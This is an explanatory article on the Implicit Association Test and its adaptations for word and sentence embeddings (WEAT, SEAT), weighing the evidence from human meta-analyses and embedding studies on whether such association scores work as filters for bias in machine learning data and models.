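# Implicit association tests as a filter for bias in machine learning data and models

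## What the implicit association test is and what a bias filter would have to do

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed sorting task that measures how strongly a person links social groups with traits, or with good and bad feelings. Researchers infer the strength of a link from response speed, so the person doesn't have to state an opinion. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz, psychologists at the University of Washington, introduced the test in 1998. Since 2016, computer scientists have built versions of it for machine learning models, which pick up associations between words from their training text.

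A bias filter is a test whose score a developer uses to decide whether to keep, remove, change or further examine a dataset or a model. The adapted tests are appealing as filters because they are easy to run, since most need only some word lists and access to the model. But a test can detect associations very well and still be a poor guide to how a model will treat people.

### The test for people

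Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduce the implicit association test with a thought experiment. Someone has to say "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, which is easy. Then the rule for names is reversed, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. The person now slows down or makes mistakes, because the items that share a response are not associated in memory.

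The IAT does this with two computer keys. In the version that measures attitudes to race, one item at a time appears on the screen. It is either a first name that Americans recognise as Black or White (Latonya, Meredith) or a pleasant or unpleasant word (lucky, poison). The 1998 procedure had five steps. The form that is standard today has seven blocks, because it counts practice and test separately for each combined task:

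| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Black names | White names |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 (practice) | 20 | Black names and pleasant words | White names and unpleasant words |
| 4 (test) | 40 | Black names and pleasant words | White names and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | White names | Black names |
| 6 (practice) | 20 | White names and pleasant words | Black names and unpleasant words |
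| 7 (test) | 40 | White names and pleasant words | Black names and unpleasant words |

A person who links pleasantness more strongly with White names than with Black names will respond faster in blocks 6 and 7 than in blocks 3 and 4. Half of the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order, because practice at one pairing tends to interfere with the other.

The original score was a difference between average response times, after a logarithmic transformation. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, replaced it with the D score, which most researchers now use. The calculation discards any response slower than ten seconds, and drops a participant altogether if more than a tenth of the responses took less than 300 milliseconds, a sign of pressing keys without reading. A wrong answer carries a time penalty, for instance the block's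 average time for correct answers plus 600 milliseconds. With M for the average time in a block and SD for the standard deviation (the typical spread) of all response times in a pair of blocks, the score is then:

D = ½ × [(M₃ − M₆) / SD₃,₆ + (M₄ − M₇) / SD₄,₇]

Suppose a participant averages 900 milliseconds in block 3 and 800 in block 6, with a spread of 250. The practice blocks give 100/250, or 0.40. If the averages in the test blocks are 820 and 700 with a spread of 240, those blocks give 0.50, and D is 0.45. *DscoreApp* (Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto, 2020) reproduces the conventional cut-offs, in which scores from 0.15 count as slight, from 0.35 as moderate and from 0.65 as strong, so this person shows a moderate preference for White names. Dividing by the spread matters because slow responders produce larger gaps in milliseconds whatever their attitudes, so a raw difference would partly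 measure slowness.

Two features of the D score carry over to its machine versions. The score is relative. It compares two groups, so a score of zero can come from someone who links both with pleasant words or from someone who links neither. The score is also indirect. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend reading "implicit" as "indirectly measured", not as "unconscious". Researchers have long disputed how well the scores predict what people do.

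### How a model learns associations from text

A model can learn associations between words from the other words that appear near them. In an invented corpus (the body of text used for training), "nurse" appears nine times near "hospital" and once near "engine", while "mechanic" appears once near "hospital" and nine times near "engine". With the "hospital" count first, the list for "nurse" is (9, 1) and the list for "mechanic" is (1, 9). If "she" appears six times near "hospital" and twice near "engine", its list is (6, 2), which is much more like the list for "nurse". The model can therefore associate "she" with "nurse" even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

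An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. GloVe, a widely used method from 2014, compresses counts of how often words appear near each other into about 300 numbers per word, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. The compression strengthens patterns that are weak in the raw counts.

To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide the total by the lengths of both vectors. The result ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). In the invented corpus, the cosine similarity of "she" and "nurse" is 0.98, and that of "she" and "mechanic" is 0.42.

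This number made an IAT for machines possible. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) assumed that closeness between embeddings is analogous to a fast response on the human test. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, such as Black and White names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. It measures whether the first set of targets lies closer to one set of attributes than the second set does. They took the word lists from the psychological studies and used whole lists because a single word often has several meanings. The final version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan), appeared in *Science* in 2017.

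The analogy has limits, which its inventors acknowledged. An IAT measures one person at a time, while an embedding pools the writing of many people who are not a sample of any definable population. The "subjects" in the embedding test's statistics are words. Both tests report an effect size, but a value of 1.5 does not mean the same thing on both.

Later adaptations don't use embeddings. Some ask a chat model to pair each word in a list with one of two groups. The newest adaptation tests reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) describes how he and a colleague gave such models a sorting task like the IAT and counted reasoning tokens, the small units of text in those steps, instead of measuring milliseconds. Any number these tests produce is an association score.

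A score from embeddings is an intrinsic measure of bias, because researchers calculate it from the model's internal representations without giving the model a task. An extrinsic measure comes from the results of a task, such as the gap in error rates between two groups or the share of each group that a model recommends for interview. Most people worry mainly about downstream discrimination, meaning worse treatment of a group in the task or decision for which someone actually uses the model. Prompted tests on chat models fall between the two kinds of measure. They are based on the model's answers, but to tasks that people don't use chat models for, such as matching adjectives with first names.

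An association inside a model can lead to unequal results. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give a deliberately crude example, a tool that rates film reviews by adding up how close each word lies to positive and to negative words. If White names lie closer to the positive words, a review that mentions a White actor gets a better rating than the same review with a Black actor's name. The association directly changes this tool's output, but in most real systems the result also depends on fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), other information about the case, and the rule that converts the output into a decision. Each of these can weaken the association, strengthen it or make it irrelevant.

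### Three things called "bias"

The word "bias" does not mark these distinctions. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that researchers used "racial bias" for quite different things. These included embeddings in which Black names lie closer to unpleasant words, sentiment tools that score a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. Only the toxicity example concerns how a system treats the people who wrote the text.

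In its weakest sense, a bias is any statistical association that a model has learned, such as that of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. A model needs such regularities to interpret language. A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, which may be false, exaggerated or roughly true as an average. Unequal treatment concerns what happens to people when a model is used. A model can contain a stereotype that never affects its decisions, and it can treat groups unequally for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, for example because its training data included too little text in one group's dialect.

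Blodgett and colleagues also separate allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or leaves it out. They rightly regard representational harm as serious in its own right, since a search engine that returns insulting stereotypes does damage even if nobody loses a job. But a filter that promises fairer hiring has to make the distribution of jobs fairer. Thirty of the papers in the survey gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers with this motive usually supported it by imagining an effect on CV screening.

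Whether an association is acceptable depends on how it is used as well as whether it is accurate. Most programmers in the United States are men, and an embedding that places "programmer" nearer to "man" than to "woman" reflects that fact. A historian of the labour market might want this information. But if an employer's screening tool relies on it, a woman starts with a lower score than a man with the same degree and experience, because of who held such jobs before rather than anything about her.

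An association test computes its score the same way for insects and for ethnic groups. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reserve the word "prejudice" for biases that do harm, and argue that only the consequences identify them. If they are right, an association score alone cannot pick out the harmful cases, and somebody who knows the society and the intended use has to decide which associations count as harmful. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan concluded that developers should decide explicitly what is acceptable in a system instead of trying to remove the biases from language.

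### Where a developer could use the score

The earliest place to apply a bias filter is the training data. A developer could score a corpus, find the documents that contribute most to an unwanted association, and leave them out. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives a method for tracing an embedding's bias back to its sources in the text. Filtering works only if the association comes from documents that the developer can identify and do without. If it is spread thinly over millions of ordinary sentences, deleting a few thousand will change little, and deleting all of them will leave no corpus. Removing the documents must also reduce bias in models other than the one used to score them, since developers will want to score the data with a small model before they train a large one. Finally, filtering has to improve how the trained model treats people as well as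 its score on the test.

To approve or reject finished models, a filter must rank them in roughly the right order, so that models with higher scores discriminate more in the intended task. It doesn't need to show where an association came from. The ranking must also hold when the tester substitutes equally reasonable words or rephrases a prompt, or else the verdict depends on the tester. The filter also needs a pass mark. Even on the human test, critics have argued that the point of no racial preference lies about half a standard deviation above zero, while Greenwald and colleagues defend zero. A pass mark for models needs a firmer basis, and the obvious one is measured harm in the task.

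Debiasing, which means changing data, embeddings or a model to lower measured bias, is the most demanding use of a score because the score becomes the target. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) treats gender bias as a direction in the embedding space. An algorithm can then remove that direction from words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations, while keeping the difference between "mother" and "father". For debiasing to reduce discrimination, the association that the test measures must help cause the discrimination, not just correlate with it. If both result from something else, such as skewed examples in the task's own training data, a developer can reduce the score to zero without changing how applicants are treated. Debiasing must also preserve the associations that the model needs for its task.

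### False alarms and misses

A filter can raise a false alarm by flagging data or a model that would have done no harm, or it can miss data or a model that does harm. If 20 of 100 candidate models would discriminate in the job at hand, and a filter flags 30 models including 15 of those 20, it has missed five harmful models and half of the models it flagged were fine. A stricter threshold would catch some of the five but raise more false alarms, while a looser one would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful models. Only a better test reduces both errors together. Counting the errors requires an extrinsic measure to show which 20 models were harmful.

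The weak sense of "bias" is an obvious source of false alarms. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) points out that many properties of embeddings are useful and socially harmless, and that the problematic ones can harm people only when an application uses them. The link between "programmer" and "man" matters in a recruitment tool but probably not in a program that sorts engineering manuals by subject.

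Bias tests often miss bias because of what their designers choose to test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who never thinks of caste, and so doesn't notice an embedding's bias against certain Indian surnames. The paper proposes an algorithm that searches an embedding for biased associations without a list drawn up in advance. This helps with forgotten groups, but not with discrimination that involves no group words. SE-ML's *Test for Social Bias in Training Data*, a guideline for software engineers, warns that a neighbourhood can stand in for race. It cites the racially biased coverage of Amazon's one-day delivery service, where a word test on names would have had nothing to examine.

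Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on how the filter is used. When a developer is choosing training data, a false alarm leads them to discard text, which may harm the group the filter was meant to protect if the discarded documents discuss that group. A miss is usually worse when a developer is approving a model, because the model goes into service with a passing score and the people who run it have less reason to check its decisions.

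## Studies of people: what the test predicts about behaviour

Much of the credibility of the machine versions of the IAT comes from the human test. The human test's credibility depends on whether people get similar scores when they retake it (reliability) and whether people with higher scores discriminate more (predictive validity).

### One person's score and a group's average

Psychologists check reliability by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The IAT's test-retest correlation is typically between 0.5 and 0.6, according to *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015). Good questionnaires often reach 0.8 or more.

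If the reliability is 0.55 and the standard deviation of D scores in the population is 0.40, the typical random error in one person's score is 0.40 × √(1 − 0.55), or about 0.27. A participant with a D of 0.45, a "moderate" preference for White names, could then have a true score from −0.08 to 0.98 (a 95 per cent range), which covers everything from no preference to a strong one. In a sample of 1,000 people most of these errors cancel out, and the group's average is accurate to within about 0.025.

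The test can therefore be used to compare regions or decades quite well, but it reveals very little about an individual. Greenwald and colleagues accept this, and warn that using scores to pick out likely discriminators risks "undesirably high rates of erroneous classifications", even though Greenwald and Nosek are officers of Project Implicit, the non-profit that offers the test online. Project Implicit also tells people on its website not to use the test for diagnosis. Even so, scores come up in personnel evaluations and hiring discussions, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*.

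Averaging scores removes only random errors. If something other than an association slows nearly everybody down on the same pairing, its effect will remain in the average score of a million people.

### Three meta-analyses

Three large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated how closely IAT scores correlate with behaviour. In the first, from 2009, Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation with behaviour of 0.274 for the IAT and 0.361 for questionnaires that ask people directly about their attitudes. In studies of race involving Black and White Americans, the IAT had the higher correlation, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for the questionnaires. This was the best evidence for the idea behind the test, that it picks up attitudes people would rather not admit to.

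Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, looked only at race and ethnicity, found a lower average and called the IAT a poor predictor. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, assembled a much larger set of studies, which also covered gender, age, sexuality and illness. Their average was the lowest of the three, and their team included Greenwald, one of the test's inventors.

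| Meta-analysis | Size | What counted as behaviour | Average correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | 122 reports, 14,900 people | Behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions in nine fields, including consumer choice and close relationships | 0.274 |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | 46 reports, 5,433 people | Interpersonal behaviour, small gestures, judgments of people, policy preferences, response times and brain activity | 0.141 |
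| Kurdi and colleagues, 2018 | 217 reports, 36,071 people | 18 categories, including seating distance, sentencing decisions, sharing of resources, ideology and academic performance | About 0.10 |

Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for, which is about 7.5 per cent for the first, 2 per cent for the second and 1 per cent for the third.

The gap between the first two comes mostly from decisions about what to include. The 2009 team kept correlations that they expected from theory or from what the original researchers had said. Oswald and colleagues included any study whose outcome arguably measured discrimination. Greenwald and colleagues compared the two datasets in their 2015 reply and found that the 100 correlations that appeared identically in both averaged 0.259, while 52 that the 2009 rule would have excluded averaged 0.025. Many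 of the weak results concerned how participants treated White people, which race IAT scores did not predict at all. Greenwald and colleagues admit that this is odd, since the test depends on attitudes to White people as much as on attitudes to Black people.

Both rules are defensible. The narrow one shows how well the test performs where experts expect it to work. The broad one is a closer fit for screening people or models for discrimination in general, because a screener can't drop the cases where the score turns out to be irrelevant.

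The correlations also vary widely around these averages. Kurdi and colleagues calculated that 90 per cent of true correlations in this field should lie between −0.14 and 0.32, so in some settings people with higher scores discriminate slightly less. The correlation was 0.37 in the 13 samples with the best design. These used the standard IAT with clearly opposite attributes, measured behaviour towards two groups instead of one, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. It was 0.02 in the six samples that did worst on these points.

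The 0.37 may overstate how well the test predicts behaviour. One of the criteria was that a study's abstract presented the link with behaviour as its main subject, and researchers may have written their abstracts that way because they had found a link. The coders who judged how well test and behaviour matched could also see the results. When a coder who could not see the results judged the match, those judgments no longer predicted the correlation.

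Most of the underlying studies were too small to be informative on their own. The median sample was 40 people, enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.43 but nothing weaker. The average correlation was similar in laboratories (0.100) and in the field (0.092). The type of behaviour may matter more. Sharing out resources, the closest of the 18 categories to allocational harm, had an average correlation of −0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. Three other categories also showed no significant link, but three of these four contained fewer than ten studies each, so the results are only weak evidence that no link exists.

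### Do small correlations matter?

The defenders' main reply is that a weak correlation can still mean a lot of discrimination. One of the two mechanisms Greenwald and colleagues give is scale. Using figures on police stops in New York City, they assume a correlation of 0.148 between officers' IAT scores and how unequally those officers stop Black and White people. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it, the gap between Black and White stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7 per cent of all stops.

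Small differences can also grow through repetition. Suppose majority members get through a hurdle 99 per cent of the time and minority members 98 per cent of the time. After 25 such hurdles, 77.8 per cent of the majority have never failed, compared with 60.3 per cent of the minority. The gap has grown from one point to more than 17, although the correlation between group and outcome at each hurdle is only 0.041.

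The arithmetic is correct and gives a good reason to take small biases seriously, but it is weaker support for the test. The 0.041 describes how strongly group membership affects the outcome, whereas the correlations in the meta-analyses describe how well IAT scores distinguish people who discriminate more from people who discriminate less. Group membership can affect outcomes with grave consequences even when the correlation with IAT scores is close to zero, for instance if everyone discriminates to the same small degree. The paper's comparison with the "four-fifths rule", which American courts use to spot possible discrimination, has the same problem. A result fails this rule if one group gets a favourable outcome less than 80 per cent as often as another. This can happen at a correlation of 0.111, but that is again a correlation between group and outcome.

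The police example uses the right kind of correlation, though a hypothetical one. It compares officers with low scores to officers with high scores, and doesn't show that lowering an officer's score would change who that officer stops.

### Changing the score

Experiments are needed to test whether changing people's implicit associations changes their behaviour, the human counterpart of asking whether debiasing a model's associations changes its decisions. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. About two thirds of the samples took an IAT and the rest took similar indirect tests. The researchers sorted the experimental treatments into 12 categories and used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. For example, if some studies compare treatment A with B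 and others compare A with C, the method can also estimate the difference between B and C.

Treatments changed scores only slightly. Those that directly weakened an association, for example by repeatedly showing people the opposite pairing, lowered scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a neutral condition. Giving people a goal, such as avoiding prejudice, lowered them by 0.29. These figures may be too high, because the pattern of results suggested that some small studies with null findings were missing.

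Behaviour changed less than test scores did. Directly weakening an association changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. The researchers then tested for mediation, meaning whether the change in scores accounted for the change in behaviour, and found no sign of it in the 63 samples with enough data. Treatments that made participants feel threatened shifted behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but left scores about the same, although only six procedures of this kind had measured behaviour.

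This is a serious problem for the theory that automatic associations drive discrimination, but does not refute it. More than 80 per cent of the samples consisted entirely of university students, only 3 per cent received treatment over several sessions, and the outcomes ranged from maths tests to how near people with a spider phobia would go to a spider. Scores and behaviour also correlated at only about 0.09 in these studies, so even if that link were wholly causal, a drop of 0.23 in the score would change behaviour by about 0.02 standard deviations. Sixty-three mostly small samples could easily miss an effect that small. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to reduce discrimination, because even an effect of 0.02 would be of little practical use.

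### Caution and self-reports

Two papers from 2026 have added to the doubts. The first, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, concerns what the score measures. Kyle LaFollette, Doroteja Rubez, Heath Demaree and Amit Goldenberg reanalysed IAT data on 39 topics, from age and race to economic policy. *New study challenges the core assumption* (Dolan, 2026) reports 109,000 sessions, and *Chicago Booth Review* reports more than 115,000 people.

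They fitted a racing diffusion model, which treats each answer as a race between the two possible responses. Evidence for each builds up over time, and the person presses the key for whichever first reaches a threshold. Someone can be slow because the evidence builds up slowly, as it should when a pairing goes against an association, or because the threshold is high. In a simplified version with a threshold of 100 units and evidence arriving at 0.2 units per millisecond, a decision takes 500 milliseconds. It takes 625 milliseconds if the rate falls to 0.16, or if the rate stays at 0.2 and the threshold rises to 125. Two people who differ only in which of these changes slowed them get the same D score, but error rates can be used in the model to separate the two causes, because a higher threshold makes mistakes rarer and slower evidence makes them more common.

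Dolan reports that caution affected scores more than automatic associations did. People tended to become more careful on the incompatible pairings in particular, which made them look more biased than they were. The D score's correction for slow responders does not remove the effect of caution that rises in only one condition. A larger sample does not help either, because nearly everyone's error is in the same direction.

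The researchers say that their study does not invalidate the IAT. One reason not to go that far is that something must make people more careful on one pairing than on the other, and an obvious candidate is an association that makes the pairing feel awkward. The extra caution might then be partly a result of the association and not just a contaminant, although a score that mixes the two is still a poor measure of either.

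The second paper, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026), returns to prediction. It reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team, which included researchers from all three meta-analyses, gave 2,114 White Americans several indirect tests, questionnaires about racial attitudes, and established laboratory tasks that measure discrimination. They then repeated the analysis under many defensible sets of choices, so that the result would not depend on any one set.

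Self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and the indirect tests explained about 2.5 per cent more. Both figures come from models that correct for measurement error, so they are not comparable with the squared correlations from the meta-analyses. The behavioural tasks were also not very reliable. Still, self-reports predicted behaviour better than the indirect tests did, which reverses the 2009 result for race. An editorial, *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, had already called the test's added value over self-reports negligible.

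Researchers on both sides of the debate wrote the paper, which includes their disagreement and allows for both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. The indirect tests did add something to the prediction of behaviour, and some evidence suggested they added more among people with weaker self-control or less motivation to hide prejudice. The researchers agree that the next step is to study organisations where people must answer for their decisions.

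### What carries over to models

An embedding has no response times, so caution cannot distort its score. The same word lists applied to the same embedding also give the same score every time. This removes the kind of unreliability that test-retest studies measure, though a different choice of words can still change the result. Reasoning models are a partial exception. If a model writes more reasoning tokens on an incompatible pairing, the pairing may be harder for it, or its training may have led it to check its answer whenever race or gender comes up. The token count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, just as response time alone can't in people.

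Sceptics have long suspected that the human IAT picks up general cultural knowledge instead of personal prejudice, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*. This is true of the machine version, because an embedding summarises what a culture has written and has no personal attitudes.

The weak link between test scores and behaviour has little to do with reaction times, so there is no reason to expect a stronger link in models. If the results from people carry over, an association score will predict a model's decisions only when the test closely matches the task, and lowering the score may not change those decisions. Developers have to test directly on models whether the score predicts decisions and whether lowering it changes them.

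A filter also uses the score to judge individual cases, which the IAT's defenders advise against. Their argument about scale applies even more strongly to models, since a single hiring tool may assess more applicants than any human recruiter and a slight bias would affect all of them. Finding biased models is therefore more important, but the score is no better at finding them. Developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can run a model on the same application a thousand times and change only the name. The IAT exists because people can hide their attitudes and researchers can rarely watch them make the same decision twice.

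## Measurements of word and image embeddings

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) calculates its score from four lists of words. Later tests for sentences and images use the same formula, so they share its strengths and weaknesses.

### The formula and a worked example

Two of the lists contain target words, X and Y, and the other two contain attribute words, A and B. To compare flowers with insects, X lists flowers, Y lists the same number of insects, A lists pleasant words and B lists unpleasant words. The first step is to score each target word w:

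s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all words a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all words b in B

If "tulip" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the pleasant words (A) and 0.20 with the unpleasant words (B), its s is 0.10. A positive s means that the word is closer to A than to B. Because s is the difference between the two averages, a word's general closeness to all words does not raise it.

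The test statistic compares the two sets of targets:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size uses means instead of sums, and divides by the standard deviation of s across all the target words:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / SD of s over X and Y together

Suppose an embedding gives "tulip" and "rose" s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and "wasp" and "flea" values of −0.04 and −0.08. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The sample standard deviation of the four values is 0.084, so d is about 1.67.

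Researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large, so 1.67 looks enormous. A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce it. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits for which S is at least as large as it was for the real one. Four words allow six splits:

| Words in the first set | Words in the second set | S |
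|---|---|---|
| tulip, rose (the real split) | wasp, flea | 0.28 |
| tulip, wasp | rose, flea | 0.08 |
| tulip, flea | rose, wasp | 0.00 |
| rose, wasp | tulip, flea | 0.00 |
| rose, flea | tulip, wasp | −0.08 |
| wasp, flea | tulip, rose | −0.28 |

Only the real split reaches 0.28, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. It can't be lower with four words, because the real split is always one of the six. Eight words per set allow 12,870 splits, and 25 per set allow more than 100 trillion, so longer lists can produce tiny p-values. An implementation should count ties, as the description by Caliskan and colleagues does, because their printed formula counts only splits with a strictly larger S and would make p zero in this example.

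The effect size also has a ceiling. If every word in X had the same s and every word in Y had the same lower s, each word would lie half the gap away from the overall mean. The standard deviation would then be half the gap and d would be 2, the maximum that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give. (With the sample standard deviation and only four words, the maximum is 1.73.)

Multiplying every s by one tenth changes the four values to 0.010, 0.006, −0.004 and −0.008, the difference in means to 0.014 and the standard deviation to 0.0084, so d is still 1.67. The p-value doesn't change either. This means d measures how cleanly an association separates two sets of words, not how strong the association is. In the earlier film-review example, shrinking the values for names to a tenth would shrink the unfair gap in ratings to a tenth, but d would not change.

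If the flowers had values of 0.18 and −0.02 and the insects 0.04 and −0.16, the means would still differ by 0.14, but d would drop to 0.99 because the values within each set would vary more. A developer who ranks models by d may therefore be ranking them by how consistent the values are within each set.

### The 2017 results

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to embeddings that GloVe's developers had already trained and released, which left fewer choices that could have influenced the results. The training text, a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), yielded vectors for 2.2 million different tokens, based on which words appeared within a ten-word window of each other.

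The researchers looked for IATs that covered general social attitudes and had published word lists. They reproduced all eight that they tried:

| Association | d in people (participants) | d in the embedding (words per target set) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant words | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 (25) |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant words | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 (25) |
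| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant words | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 (32) |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 (about 39,000) | 1.81 (8) |
| Maths with male terms, arts with female terms | 0.82 (about 28,000) | 1.06 (8) |
| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 (8) |
| Mental disease with temporary, physical disease with permanent | 1.01 (135) | 1.38 (6) |
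| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's names with unpleasant words | 1.42 (about 43,000) | 1.21 (8) |

All the embedding results were statistically significant, with p-values ranging from 0.018 for maths and arts to below one in ten million for three of the others. In the 2016 version, the team also reported large, significant effects in every test when they used word2vec, another embedding method, trained on Google News. The associations therefore do not depend on a single corpus or algorithm.

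The researchers had to change one list, dropping some of the 1998 IAT's African American names because they were too rare in the web text and removing the same number of European American names at random. Both the frequency and the choice of words can affect the scores.

The team also tested names from a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs in response to 1,300 job advertisements and changed only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, the same names lay closer to pleasant words, with a d of 1.50 on one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 on a shorter one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that closeness to pleasant words corresponds to an invitation to interview. The match with employers' behaviour is suggestive, but no employer used the embedding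 to make hiring decisions.

### Word associations and the share of women in a job

A companion method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, compares the embedding with facts about the world. It takes one set of target words instead of two and gives each word a standardised score:

s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / SD of cos(w, x) over A and B together

For occupations, A contained female terms such as "woman" and "she", and B contained male ones. The researchers compared the scores of 50 occupations with the percentage of women in each, using American labour statistics for 2015. Most official job titles are longer than one word, and GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so they shortened titles, for example from "chemical engineer" to "engineer", and left out those they could not shorten sensibly. The scores correlated with the percentages at 0.90. For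 50 names that both men and women use, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

These correlations with labour statistics are better evidence for the method than the eight IAT results. Each IAT result tests only whether the embedding places the same group closer to the same attribute, whereas the correlations test whether it ranks 50 jobs in roughly the right order. The labour statistics are also independent of psychologists' word lists. Cosine similarity evidently captures something real about the society that produced the text.

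The result complicates bias filtering, because a developer who rejects text for producing high scores may be rejecting an accurate description of the labour market. The correlation also concerns the ranking of words within one embedding, whereas a filter for models has to rank different embeddings by how harmful they are. A method can rank words well and still be useless for ranking embeddings.

### Why the two effect sizes are not comparable

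The embedding's d of 1.81 for gender and career and the human figure of 0.72 have different denominators, so their ratio of two and a half doesn't measure how biased the embedding is relative to people. In a study of people, researchers divide the average difference in response times (after a logarithmic transformation) by its spread, which depends on how much the participants differ. In the WEAT, they divide by the spread across target words.

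Ignoring the logarithm, suppose that 100 people are slower on one pairing by an average of 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 50, so their d is 2. Another 100 people have the same average but a standard deviation of 200, because some have a strong association and others have none or the reverse. Their d is 0.5. If each group wrote a large body of text, embeddings trained on the two bodies of text might well be similar, because an embedding doesn't show how much the writers disagreed.

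P-values also mean different things in the IAT and the WEAT. A small p-value in an IAT study means that the result would probably hold for other people. In the WEAT, it means that randomly dividing the same target words into two groups would rarely produce as large a difference in association. Adding words to the lists can lower the WEAT p-value, but adding text from more people to the corpus does not necessarily do so. The sign of the effect, which shows which group is closer to which attribute, remains comparable between the two tests.

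### From words to sentences

GloVe gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector in sentences about money and sentences about rivers. From 2018, language models such as ELMo and BERT replaced this with contextualised embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it. It is not obvious which of a word's many vectors the WEAT should use.

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, solved this by testing whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word from the original lists into templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie" or "Jamel is here", and uses one vector for each sentence. The templates carry as little meaning as possible, so differences between the sentences should come from the inserted word. The formula for d and the permutation test stay the same.

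They ran SEAT on seven encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector. For European and African American names in sentences, d was 1.07 in InferSent, an encoder from 2017, but 0.05 in BERT and −0.38 in ELMo. By this measure, the newer models appear to lack the racial association.

A score near zero for names is no evidence that a model treats the names alike if the test can barely detect the pleasantness of flowers in that model. Nearly everybody finds flowers more pleasant than insects, so comparing the two checks whether the test works. With single words as input, the effect size d was 1.56 in InferSent but only 0.22 in BERT and −0.03 in ELMo, and the BERT and ELMo results were not significant. ELMo probably did represent the difference between flowers and insects, but the test failed to detect it. With sentences as input, d rose to 0.62 in BERT and 0.42 in ELMo, still far below the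 values for the older encoders.

Other results were inconsistent. Tests that associate maths with men and arts with women should give similar results to tests that replace maths with science, and in the simplest encoder their p-values were similar. The maths and science tests gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14 in BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 in OpenAI's first GPT model. Three sentence versions of the race test on ELMo gave p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. The test is one-sided, so a value near 1 means that the association is in the opposite direction.

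May and colleagues concluded that the sets of words did not act as coherent concepts in these encoders, so a result for one list of African American names might not hold for another. They suggested this may be because the templates are less neutral than they look, or because cosine similarity is a poor measure of likeness in newer models. They also warned that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent.

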